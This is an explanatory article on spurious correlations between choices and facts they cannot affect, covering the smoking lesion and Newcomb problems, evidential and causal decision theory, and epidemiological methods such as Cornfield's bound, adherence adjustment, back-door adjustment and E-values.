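# Spurious correlations between an agent's choices and facts its choices cannot affect

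## How a choice can be evidence about something it cannot change

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. In an imaginary world, smoking harms nobody, but some people have a lesion (a gene, in some versions) that makes them want to smoke and also tends to give them lung cancer. Smokers therefore get lung cancer far more often than other people, although quitting protects no one. The problem is whether someone should smoke if they enjoy it, know all this, and cannot find out whether they have the lesion.

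In reality, smoking does cause lung cancer. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) lists this among the causal findings that led to new public health policies. Tobacco companies promoted the common-cause story as an alternative, so the philosopher Reuben Stern calls the imaginary world "Big Tobacco's Dream".

The dream is a clear example of a common situation, in which an agent's choice is evidence about an unaffectable fact. Such a fact, like a gene or a coin already tossed, matters to the outcome, but the choice has no causal influence on it. A visit to the doctor is evidence of illness, for example, but skipping the visit does not make anyone healthier. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) traces an early published case to the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. In that case, a gene causes both a terrible disease in middle age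 and a taste for academic life, and someone who may have the gene is deciding whether to go to graduate school.

Statisticians call such correlations spurious, although this one is real and even useful. An insurer in the imaginary world, for example, would be right to charge smokers more. The correlation is misleading only if someone uses it to judge the effects of smoking.

### Two probabilities of cancer

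Among 1,000 people in that world, 200 have the lesion. Of these carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer develops in 50% of the carriers and 5% of the rest. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate.

| | Smokers | Cancers among them | Abstainers | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (200 people) | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| No lesion (800 people) | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
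| Everyone (1,000 people) | 320 | 88 | 680 | 52 |

The conditional probability P(Y | A) is how often Y holds among the cases in which someone chose A, for whatever reason. In the bottom row of the table, P(cancer | smoke) is 88 out of 320, or 27.5%, and P(cancer | abstain) is 52 out of 680, or 7.6%, so a smoker's risk is more than three times an abstainer's.

Suppose a government forces all 1,000 people to smoke. There are still 200 carriers, of whom 100 get cancer, and 800 others, of whom 40 do, so 140 people, or 14%, get cancer. If the government bans smoking instead, the same 140 people get cancer. This 14% is the interventional probability, written P(Y | do(A)), which is how often Y would hold if something outside the agent set A, so that A's usual causes no longer affected it. The do() notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

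Both calculations use the same two cancer rates, 50% and 5%, and differ only in how they weight them:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.50 × P(lesion | smoke) + 0.05 × P(no lesion | smoke) = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 27.5%

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.50 × P(lesion) + 0.05 × P(no lesion) = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 14%

Half of the people who chose to smoke are carriers, because carriers are more inclined to smoke. Among people forced to smoke, only a fifth are carriers, the same share as in the general population.

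A causal graph makes the structure plain. It has a point for each variable, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Here one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and one from the lesion to cancer, with none between smoking and cancer. The lesion is a confounder, a common cause of the choice and the outcome, which makes them correlate without the one affecting the other. Forcing people to smoke removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formalises this with one equation for each variable. To intervene on smoking, one deletes the equation that determines smoking and puts a fixed value in its place wherever smoking appears in the others. The equation for the lesion does not contain smoking, so nothing happens to the lesion. (Sjölander's own graph leaves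 room for smoking to cause some cancers too, by way of an extra arrow.)

The table also illustrates screening off. A fact T screens off A from Y if, once we know T, learning A gives us no more information about Y; in symbols, P(Y | A, T) = P(Y | T). Among carriers, 80 of 160 smokers and 20 of 40 abstainers get cancer, a rate of 50% in both groups. Among non-carriers, the rate is 5% in both groups. Lesion status therefore screens off smoking from cancer. Once a person has seen their own scan, whether they smoke gives them no more information about their cancer risk, and the 27.5% figure applies only to someone who doesn't know their lesion status.

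### Two rules for choosing

Suppose smoking is worth +10 to a person and cancer −100. Whether they should smoke then depends on which probability of cancer they use to calculate expected value, and the two main schools of decision theory use different probabilities.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value given that one performs it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose effects have the highest expected value. With u for the value of an act together with an outcome, and the sum running over the possible outcomes Y, the formulas are:

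EDT: V(A) = Σ P(Y | A) × u(A, Y)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(Y | do(A)) × u(A, Y)

Under EDT, smoking scores 10 − 0.275 × 100 = −17.5 and abstaining scores −7.6, so an EDT agent abstains. Under CDT, smoking scores 10 − 0.14 × 100 = −4 and abstaining scores −14, so a CDT agent smokes. The CDT scores differ by exactly 10, the value of the pleasure of smoking, because the risk of cancer is the same for both acts. Under EDT, the difference in risk is worth about 20 points, which outweighs the pleasure. Someone who valued smoking at +25 would smoke under either rule. A spurious correlation changes what an EDT agent does only when it is strong enough, given the stakes, to outweigh the act's other advantages.

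The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a version of CDT by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that needs no special causal probability. One lists the possible states of everything outside the agent's influence, works out the value of the act in each, and averages those values using the plain probabilities of the states. For a carrier, smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50. For anyone else, smoking is worth 10 − 5 = +5 and abstaining is worth −5. The average for smoking is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 5 = −4, as before. Smoking is better by 10 in both cases, so a person can see that CDT favors it without computing the average or knowing whether they are a carrier.

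The encyclopedia calls the contrast efficacy against auspiciousness. Abstaining is auspicious, meaning that a person would be glad to learn they were going to abstain, but it does not improve their health. Nearly everyone who has considered the case agrees with CDT. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's judgement that the agent should clearly smoke, and knows of nobody who rejects it.

EDT still has attractions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that it needs only ordinary probabilities, not causation, which philosophers have struggled to define, and that it is odd for a theory to say that rational people choose the less desirable of two acts. Many of EDT's defenders also deny that it forbids smoking in any realistic version of the case, because a person who notices their own craving already has the bad news that smoking would have given them (the "tickle defence").

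If all 1,000 people adopt CDT, they all smoke, 140 get cancer, and the average result is −4. If they all adopt EDT and reason from the table, they all abstain, 140 get cancer, and the average is −14. Each of them expected −7.6, but that was the average for abstainers in a population where most carriers smoked. Once everyone abstains, a fifth of the abstainers are carriers. Sjölander proves more generally that if people's models of the world are accurate, and their decision theory affects their welfare only through what they do, then a population following CDT does at least as well on average as one following EDT. Sjölander also notes that the lesion can influence who smokes only if some people follow neither rule. If everyone calculated from the same figures, everyone would do the same thing, and there would be no correlation to calculate from. The 27.5% describes a particular set of choosers,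 and a newcomer who applies it to their own choice is assuming that they choose as those people did.

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the quarrel between the two schools is misplaced for a related reason. They thought the disagreement depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action taken to bring that event about. Learning that a person smokes is evidence about whether they have the lesion, but learning that they were in a group ordered to smoke is not. Someone who regards their own deliberate choice as an intervention on their behaviour can therefore use ordinary conditional probabilities and still arrive at 14%. It is harder to say whether a deliberate choice should count as an intervention, given that the lesion may have shaped the deliberation.

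### Where the correlation can come from

A common cause is only one way for an act and an outcome to be correlated, and the right response depends on the source.

The act may simply affect the outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who expects to pass an exam with probability 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. If the whole difference is due to studying, the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal, and EDT and CDT both recommend studying. In real data, effects and common causes are usually mixed. Diligent students study more and would also have done better without studying, so a raw comparison of pass rates overstates the effect of studying.

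The way a sample is selected can also create a correlation. Imagine 1,000 children applying to a school, half of whom play an instrument. One in ten is gifted at mathematics, among players and non-players alike. The school admits every child who plays or is gifted, so it takes all 500 players, of whom 50 are gifted, and the 50 gifted non-players. Among the admitted children, 10% of the players and 100% of the non-players are gifted. The admissions rule produces this correlation without any common cause, and the correlation is absent among the applicants as a whole. A pupil who gave up the violin because of these figures would not become gifted at mathematics.

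Lastly, someone may have predicted the agent's choice and arranged the world based on that prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the player would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the player would take both. The player knows all of this except the forecast, and nothing the player does now can change the contents.

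The agent's choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box. Whatever it holds, taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more than taking one, so CDT agents take both. But taking only one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT agents take one. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates an evidential expected value of 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. With these prizes, EDT favors taking one box even if the predictor's accuracy is just above 50.05%.

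Formally, Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion case. A background fact determines whether the agent gets the large prize, and the agent decides whether to take a small, certain one. Yet people who agree about whether to smoke have disagreed for more than fifty years about which boxes to take.

One explanation is that the predictor's forecast depends on the agent in a way that a lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who propose a rival to both EDT and CDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, stress that the predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what it will do. They illustrate the difference by offering a CDT agent two binding contracts, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the forecast, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer spreads. The agent would sign the first because it raises the chance of a million dollars,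 but would refuse the second because it does not improve anyone's health.

Sjölander draws a similar contrast with causal graphs. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision theory to the forecast, but no such arrow runs to the lesion. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote among people who will face the boxes, assuming the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take only one box. CDT is the better choice only if moving people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a "both" forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which here is a tenth of a percentage point. With any predictor even moderately good at judging character, the increase would be larger than that.

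These arguments show only that it is better to be one sort of agent than another before the predictor arrives. Defenders of CDT can accept that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes are filled.

Neal, a statistician, suspects that the disagreement comes from vagueness about how the predictor works. In the lesion story, the common cause is a specific lesion, but in Newcomb's problem it could be any of countless influences on how a person thinks. Neal suggests that people who are unsure of the mechanism fall into what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called quasi-magical thinking, acting as if the choice could still influence the contents.

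Neal describes an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole town and fills everyone's box if most people there would take only one. Players know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A player who considers themselves typical and initially had no idea which figure was right should treat their own choice as 80% reliable evidence of the majority's, so EDT still favours taking one box. But if anyone in town gets the million, everyone does. People who take both boxes therefore always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the taunt aimed at two-boxers in the original problem ("if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?") doesn't apply.

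Neal holds that the same reasoning applies to any predictor who relies on statistics about categories of people, such as their age or schooling. But Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts, in which case the player cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. The simulation's choice does determine what goes into the box, so even CDT then favours taking one box. This persuasively explains why intuitions shift with the details of the story. It is more speculative as an explanation of why people one-box, and some one-boxers, including Ahmed, have considered versions that fully spell out the causes and still reject the inference to two-boxing.

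### Agents that learn

Philosophers usually specify the agent's probabilities and ask what it should do. An artificial agent has to learn its estimates or habits from training, and the kind of training affects which probability it acts on.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning procedure adjusts the agent so that acts with high rewards become more frequent. This doesn't require the agent to hold a theory of choice, so it may behave as if it followed evidential or causal decision theory without representing either.

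Bareinboim and colleagues sort the methods by how the learner interacts with its environment. In online learning, the agent learns from the results of its own trials, smoking on some occasions and abstaining on others. In offline learning, it works from a fixed record of choices, usually made by others, such as the table of 1,000 people without the lesion column. They also distinguish seeing, which yields P(Y | A), from doing, which yields P(Y | do(A)), and study when a learner that has only seen can work out what would happen if it acted.

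Imitation learning does not use the score. The agent learns to reproduce a demonstrator's choices, so one that copied the 1,000 people faithfully would smoke 32% of the time without any estimate of cancer. Language models are first trained to imitate human text, though developers usually add training by reward afterwards.

Training can also go wrong in a way that at least resembles acting on a spurious correlation. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Suppose a game-playing agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, and the coin lies at the far right of every training level. Because position and reward always went together in training, the agent may learn to run to the right instead of to the coin. If the coin is then somewhere else, the agent will still jump the obstacles skilfully but run past the coin.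 Whether this is the same mistake as giving up cigarettes to avoid a lesion depends on how the agent acquired its habits.

If these learners were in the imaginary world, liked smoking and could not see the lesion, which would act on the 27.5% figure and which on the 14%?

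## How epidemiologists tell a common cause from an effect

In the 1950s, several studies found that smokers got lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. R. A. Fisher, the statistician who did most to make random assignment standard in experiments, doubted that smoking was the cause. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), a pair of letters to a medical journal, he gave two other explanations that nobody had ruled out. An early stage of cancer might make people want to smoke, or a person's genotype might influence both the smoking and the cancer. The second explanation is the smoking lesion story, which Fisher proposed as a serious hypothesis about the real world.

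Doctors already had evidence that seemed to favour a direct effect of smoking on cancer. Heavy smokers got more cancer than light smokers, and people who had quit got less than people who kept smoking. Fisher answered that any theory that explained the main correlation would explain these facts too. A genotype that causes a strong craving for cigarettes might also cause a high risk of cancer, while people with a milder version might smoke little or quit easily and have a lower risk.

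Fisher then looked for evidence that genes affect smoking by comparing identical twins, who have the same genotype, with fraternal twins, who do not. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported that among German male twins, smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half). An anonymous writer in the *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might simply copy each other more. In *Cancer and Smoking*, Fisher (1958) replied with data on female twins. Habits differed in 4 of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of 26 who grew up together, so copying did not seem to be the explanation.

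These numbers are small, but they support the claim that genotype influences smoking. The hypothesis also requires that the same genes influence lung cancer, and for that Fisher had only analogies, such as the differences in cancer rates between strains of mice.

### How strong would the gene have to be?

In the best-known reply, *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors accepted that a common cause could in principle produce the correlation, and asked how strong that cause would have to be. The observed risk ratio (the smokers' cancer rate divided by the non-smokers') was about 9. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces that figure to a 1950 study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who had already adjusted for many measured traits.

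The proof is short, and Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, reprints it in full. Suppose that smoking does nothing and a gene does all the harm. Carriers get cancer at rate r₁ and everyone else at a lower rate r₂, whether or not they smoke. Let p₁ be the share of carriers among smokers and p₂ the smaller share among non-smokers. The cancer rates in the two groups are then:

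Smokers: R₁ = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₂

Non-smokers: R₂ = p₂r₁ + (1 − p₂)r₂

Write RR for the risk ratio R₁/R₂. Multiplying RR by the second line must give the first line. Dividing both sides of that equation by p₂r₁ and rearranging gives:

p₁/p₂ = RR + [r₂/(p₂r₁)] × [(1 − p₂)RR − (1 − p₁)]

The last bracket is positive, because RR is above 1 and the proportion of non-carriers is higher among non-smokers than among smokers. So p₁/p₂ is greater than RR. (If non-carriers never got the disease, r₂ would be zero and the two would be equal.) Non-carriers in both groups get some cancers too, which makes the ratio of cancer rates smaller than the ratio of gene frequencies. For the gene to explain away a risk ratio of 9, it must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

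The lesion in the imaginary world passes this test. Half of the smokers there have it, compared with 5.9% of abstainers (40 of 680), so it is 8.5 times as common among smokers. That is more than enough to produce a risk ratio of 3.6 (27.5% divided by 7.6%).

A ratio of 9 sets a much stricter limit. Even if every smoker carried the gene, no more than one non-smoker in nine could have it. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, adds that the ratio for heavy smokers was about 60, which would lower the limit to one non-smoker in sixty. Cornfield and colleagues observed that nobody had found or even suggested anything so closely tied to smoking.

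Schield remarks that Fisher's twins showed a contrast of only about two to one, and that Fisher never replied. The comparison is loose, because the twin figures measure how much genes affect smoking overall, not how common any one gene is among smokers. The inequality turns a possibility that nobody could argue against into a specific claim that people could check and that looked very unlikely, but it does not refute Fisher.

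In *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014), Ding and VanderWeele credit this argument with settling the matter. Zwahlen's account is more cautious, and probably fairer. Cornfield's team could not refute every objection and relied on the evidence as a whole, including animal experiments. They also tested rival explanations by checking their predictions. For example, the statistician Joseph Berkson had suggested that the studies might have started with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time, but it widened.

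In 2008, geneticists found part of what Fisher's hypothesis needed, a common variant near the genes for nicotine receptors that is associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%, and far more than one non-smoker in nine carries it, so it cannot account for a ninefold risk. The extra smoking may also explain some or all of the variant's link with cancer. Identical twins allow a more direct test, because if Fisher had been right, they would get lung cancer equally often even when only one of them smoked. In long-running Nordic twin studies, the smoker's risk was about five times the other twin's, although such pairs are rare and the estimate is imprecise.

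### The men who took their placebos

The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack, shows how strong a spurious correlation can be even in carefully collected data. Murray and Hernán (2016) describe its design in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. Between 1966 and 1969, 53 centres enrolled men aged 30 to 64 and randomly assigned them to one of five drugs or a placebo, without telling the men or their doctors which. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which lowers blood fats. The full dose was nine capsules a day. At visits every four months, staff estimated how many of the prescribed capsules each man had taken by asking him or counting what was left.

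After five years, 20.0% of the 1,103 men on clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of the 2,789 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. In 1980, the investigators divided each group into good adherers, who had taken at least 80% of their capsules, and poor adherers, who had taken less.

| Five-year mortality | Good adherers | Poor adherers |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
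| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The gap is even larger in the second row, among men whose capsules contained no drug, so the gap in the first row does not show that clofibrate saves lives when people take it.

Taking a placebo faithfully is a choice that predicts survival without causing it. Suppose a man knew he was on placebo and judged each act by the death rate among people who had done it. He would take nine inert capsules a day for five years, expecting to raise his chance of survival by 13 percentage points, though making himself take them would do nothing for his heart.

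Epidemiologists call this the healthy-adherer effect. One explanation is that people who take their capsules also look after themselves in other ways. Another is that illness interferes with taking them. In the trial, smokers and men with heart failure or angina were more likely to fall below 80% adherence. Both explanations may be true, but a careful temperament is there from the start, whereas a man's health can change during the trial and change his behaviour.

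The same pattern appears in other trials. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* describes a later trial of aspirin after heart attacks. About 22% of poor adherers died in both the aspirin and the placebo group, compared with 6.1% of good adherers on aspirin and 5.1% on placebo. It also cites a meta-analysis in which the odds of death were 44% lower for good adherers to placebo and 45% lower for good adherers to real drugs. When the drug was harmful, however, good adherers died more often, so a real effect can apparently outweigh the spurious one.

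The correlation also appears in women. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites an earlier analysis in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.56 times the death rate of those who took more.

### What adjustment removed

The 1980 investigators tried to remove the difference by adjusting for 40 traits recorded at the start of the trial, such as age, blood pressure and earlier heart attacks, but the gap in the placebo group shrank only from 13.1 to 9.4 points. Many researchers concluded that good and poor adherers differ in ways no data set can capture, and that comparing them is hopeless.

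Murray and Hernán reanalysed the placebo group with newer methods. When a man missed a visit, the original analysis had counted him as taking no capsules in the period before it. Men who were about to die were more likely to miss visits, so this made them look like poor adherers. The new analysis assumed that a man who missed a visit had kept taking capsules at the same rate as before, and dropped him after three missed visits in a row.

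The second change was to adjust for changes in the men's health during the trial, such as new heart failure. This was done with inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to men who behaved unexpectedly given their health so far. For example, a man who kept taking his capsules despite getting sicker also represents similar men who stopped. In the weighted data, those aspects of health no longer predict who takes the capsules.

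When missed visits were no longer counted as zero, the gap was 11.0 points before adjustment and 7.0 after adjustment for the traits recorded at the start. Adjusting for later changes in health as well reduced it to 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Both changes contributed to the reduction, since a gap of 7.6 points remained when Murray and Hernán adjusted for later health but counted missed visits as zero again.

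Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, used a method that also accounted for when each man died, and their main estimate fell almost exactly to zero. The 2016 result is still better evidence that measured traits can account for most of the difference, because the 2018 interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2 points and even the unadjusted gap in that analysis was statistically compatible with zero.

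*Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the same trial to compare ways of choosing what to adjust for. Adjusting only for traits recorded at the start left the estimates biased, and the choice of traits made little difference. The 1980 team seems to have mainly lacked a method for using what they had learned about the men after the trial began.

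All these researchers knew that a placebo almost certainly has no effect on mortality, so they could tell when an adjustment had failed. Researchers rarely have this advantage in practice.

### When the treated die more often

The healthy-adherer effect makes a useless treatment look good, but confounding by indication can bias results in the other direction. Doctors give treatments to people who need them, so treated patients are often sicker to begin with. They may die more often than untreated patients, which makes the treatment look harmful even if it helps.

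Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are severely ill. Doctors treat most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among them | Untreated | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (200 people) | 160 | 48 | 40 | 16 |
| Mild (800 people) | 160 | 8 | 640 | 64 |
| Everyone (1,000 people) | 320 | 56 | 680 | 80 |

The treatment lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Yet 17.5% of all treated patients die, compared with 11.8% of the untreated. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A patient who refused the treatment because of the overall death rates would be making the same mistake as someone who gives up smoking to avoid having the lesion, but the consequences would be much worse, because the treatment saves lives.

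### Randomisation

The most reliable way to separate an effect from a common cause is to let chance make the choice. If a coin decides who gets the drug, neither illness nor temperament can influence the decision, and in a large trial the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody has thought of measuring. In the causal graph, the coin replaces every arrow into the treatment, so the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal. (A learning agent that sometimes tries actions at random gets the same benefit.)

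This assumes that the coin affects health only through the treatment, which is why trials use placebos and do not tell patients or doctors who is getting the treatment. It also assumes that patients do not drop out of the two groups for different reasons.

A trial shows only the effects of what it randomised. The Coronary Drug Project randomised which capsules the men received, but each man decided whether to swallow them. Many statisticians therefore use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone offered a treatment with everyone not offered it, regardless of who took it. The James Lind Library article describes this as the safest approach. Murray and Hernán reply that patients want to know what a drug does if they take it, and that the intention-to-treat figure understates both benefits and harms when many people do not take it. They would report both that figure and a carefully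 adjusted estimate of the effect of taking the drug.

For smoking, a trial was never a realistic option. No one could have assigned thousands of people to smoke for decades.

### Adjusting for measured causes

If the confounder is on record, its influence can be removed by calculation. One finds how often the outcome occurs for each act within each group, then averages over the groups according to their shares of the whole population. With z for the value of the confounder, the formula is:

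P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z)

This is back-door adjustment. A back-door path is a route through the causal graph from the choice to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the choice, such as smoking ← lesion → cancer. For the 1,000 people in the imaginary world, a fifth of whom have the lesion, the formula gives:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 80/160 × 0.2 + 8/160 × 0.8 = 14%

P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 20/40 × 0.2 + 32/640 × 0.8 = 14%

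The calculation estimates what would happen if everyone were forced to smoke, using records of people who chose whether to smoke. For the imaginary treatment, the same formula gives a death rate of 10% if everyone receives it and 16% if nobody does, so the treatment reduces deaths, although the raw comparison made it appear to increase them.

The formula gives the right answer only if the adjustment blocks every back-door path and each act occurs in every group. If no carrier ever abstained, there would be no data on carriers who do. The lesion must also be measured accurately. If a scan detects it in only a random half of carriers, adjusting for the scan result gives a cancer risk of 23% for smoking and 10.7% for abstaining. The gap falls only from 20 points to 12, because undetected carriers are still more likely to smoke than non-carriers. The 1980 adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project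 was incomplete in much the same way.

Adjusting for everything on record can introduce errors. In the real world, where smoking does cause cancer, comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would hide much of the harm. Adjusting for a shared result of two traits can create a correlation between them, as the admissions rule did with music and mathematics. Debertin and colleagues recommend starting from a list of everything that might affect the outcome. Adjusting for something that predicts only the choice can make the remaining bias worse.

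### Bounding the causes nobody measured

Researchers can still ask Cornfield's question when their data may lack an important confounder. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an overview of causal inference, calls the 1959 paper the first and arguably most successful application of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much hidden factors could change a result. Researchers have since developed many more methods of this kind.

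A confounder has two links, one to the choice and one to the outcome. Let a be how many times as common it is among smokers as among non-smokers, and b how many times it multiplies the risk of cancer. Cornfield's reasoning requires each of them to be at least as large as the observed risk ratio. Ding and VanderWeele, in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), consider both links together and find a stricter limit. The largest risk ratio that the confounder can produce alone is:

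ab / (a + b − 1)

"Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions" applies its formula to a historical study in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene linked to both smoking and lung cancer by risk ratios of 10.73 would just satisfy Cornfield's conditions, but by this formula it could make smokers' risk at most 5.6 times that of non-smokers.

The E-value is the strength that both links would need if they were equally strong. Setting a = b and solving for the observed ratio RR gives:

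E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 10.73, the E-value is about 21. Even at the lower end of the study's confidence interval, 8.02, it is 15.5. For the imaginary world's ratio of 3.6, it is about 6.7. The lesion's links, 8.5 and 10, are both stronger than that.

The calculation assumes very little about the confounder, but researchers still have to judge whether one that strong is plausible, and they can misjudge it. In the Coronary Drug Project, poor adherers to placebo died 1.87 times as often as good adherers, which gives an E-value of 3.1. A researcher might well have doubted that anything unmeasured was so closely tied to both adherence and death, yet nearly all of that difference must have been spurious. Several modest confounders can together produce a large bias, and the E-value does not cover errors from other sources, such as the treatment of missed visits.

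Schield quotes a related caution from the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke that a large risk ratio makes it hard to think of a confounder that could explain it, but does not prove that none exists. Vandenbroucke also cautions that a small ratio is not necessarily due to confounding.

Researchers use this method regularly. *The impossible confounder* (2025) applies a looser version of the bound to COVID-19 vaccines, to find how strongly a hidden difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people would have to affect the disease to account for the vaccines' apparent protection. In the case studies of *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), language models calculate E-values and suggest what the unmeasured confounders might be. The calculation is quick, but thinking of good candidates requires knowledge of the subject.

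### Negative controls

Epidemiologists can also detect hidden confounding with a negative control, a comparison that resembles the one of interest but in which the choice cannot plausibly affect the outcome. If a correlation appears anyway, something other than an effect of the choice is producing it and may also be distorting the main result. In the clofibrate trial, the placebo group served as a negative control.

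The control can also be an outcome. In *The Association between Statin use and Outcomes Potentially Attributable to an Unhealthy Lifestyle in Older Adults*, Patrick, Shrank and colleagues looked at adverse events that they thought statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, did not affect. Statin users had a 13% lower rate of these events. People who kept taking their statins also used more preventive health services, which suggests they were more careful about their health in general. Attributing every difference between users and non-users to statins would therefore exaggerate the drugs' benefits. Researchers have also found fewer car and workplace accidents among people who took their placebos consistently.

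A negative control can mislead in two ways. First, the effect assumed to be impossible may be real. Believing in a placebo can relieve pain, so placebo adherence would be a poor control in a study of painkillers. Second, the control may not share the confounder that matters. Researchers might learn from accident rates that good adherers are cautious people, but they could not use those rates to detect a gene that affects only smoking and the lungs.

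## How knowing one's own motive removes the correlation

To adjust for a confounder, an epidemiologist must measure it or something on the causal path from it to the choice. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, someone deciding whether to smoke may already have such a measurement, because they can tell whether they have the craving even though they cannot see the lesion. The tickle defence is the argument that an agent who knows its own inclination already has all the evidence about the confounder that its act could provide, so EDT agrees with CDT.

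The "tickle" is any feeling that reveals the hidden fact. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, applies the idea to Newcomb's problem by imagining a player whose little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the box. A player who feels the tickle learns nothing more about the contents by choosing one box, so even an EDT agent will take both.

For the smoking lesion, the argument runs as follows:

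1. The lesion influences whether people smoke only by giving them a craving.
2. The agent knows whether they have the craving.
3. Given that knowledge, their choice tells them nothing more about whether they have the lesion.
4. Smoking is correlated with cancer only because of the lesion, so their choice tells them nothing more about cancer either.
5. EDT therefore assigns the same risk of cancer to both acts, as CDT does, and both theories recommend smoking.

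### The lesion figures with a craving added

Suppose that 87.5% of carriers and 12.5% of everyone else crave cigarettes. Of those with a craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without one, whether or not they have the lesion. The overall smoking rates are therefore still 80% for carriers and 20% for everyone else. The table doubles the population to 2,000 so that all the counts are whole numbers.

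| | People | Carriers among them | Share of carriers | Cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smoke | 495 | 315 | 63.6% | 33.6% |
| Craving, abstain | 55 | 35 | 63.6% | 33.6% |
| No craving, smoke | 145 | 5 | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| No craving, abstain | 1,305 | 45 | 3.4% | 6.6% |

A craving is far from proof of the lesion, because more than a third of the people who have one are not carriers. It screens off smoking from the lesion all the same. Bayes' rule shows why:

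P(lesion | craving, smoke) = P(lesion | craving) × P(smoke | craving, lesion) / P(smoke | craving) = 0.636 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 63.6%

The two 0.9s cancel because cravers with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than cravers without it.

With smoking worth +10 and cancer −100, an EDT agent who notices a craving scores smoking at 10 − 33.6 = −23.6 and abstaining at −33.6. One who notices no craving scores smoking at 10 − 6.6 = +3.4 and abstaining at −6.6. The agent smokes in both cases. (Someone without a craving might enjoy smoking less, but the conclusion holds as long as they enjoy it at all.) A CDT agent with the same knowledge computes the same four scores. Noticing a craving is bad news under either theory because it raises the risk of cancer from 14% to 33.6%, but the agent learns this before choosing, and abstaining doesn't change it.

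The original figure was 27.5% because about 77% of smokers have a craving, compared with 4% of abstainers. An EDT agent who reasons from the whole population treats the decision to smoke as a sign of a craving, which they could have checked for directly. In the causal graph, the craving sits on the back-door path, smoking ← craving ← lesion → cancer, and noticing it blocks the path just as recording the lesion would. Averaging the two risks over the 550 people with a craving and the 1,450 without again gives 14%, the interventional probability.

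### From a craving to beliefs and desires

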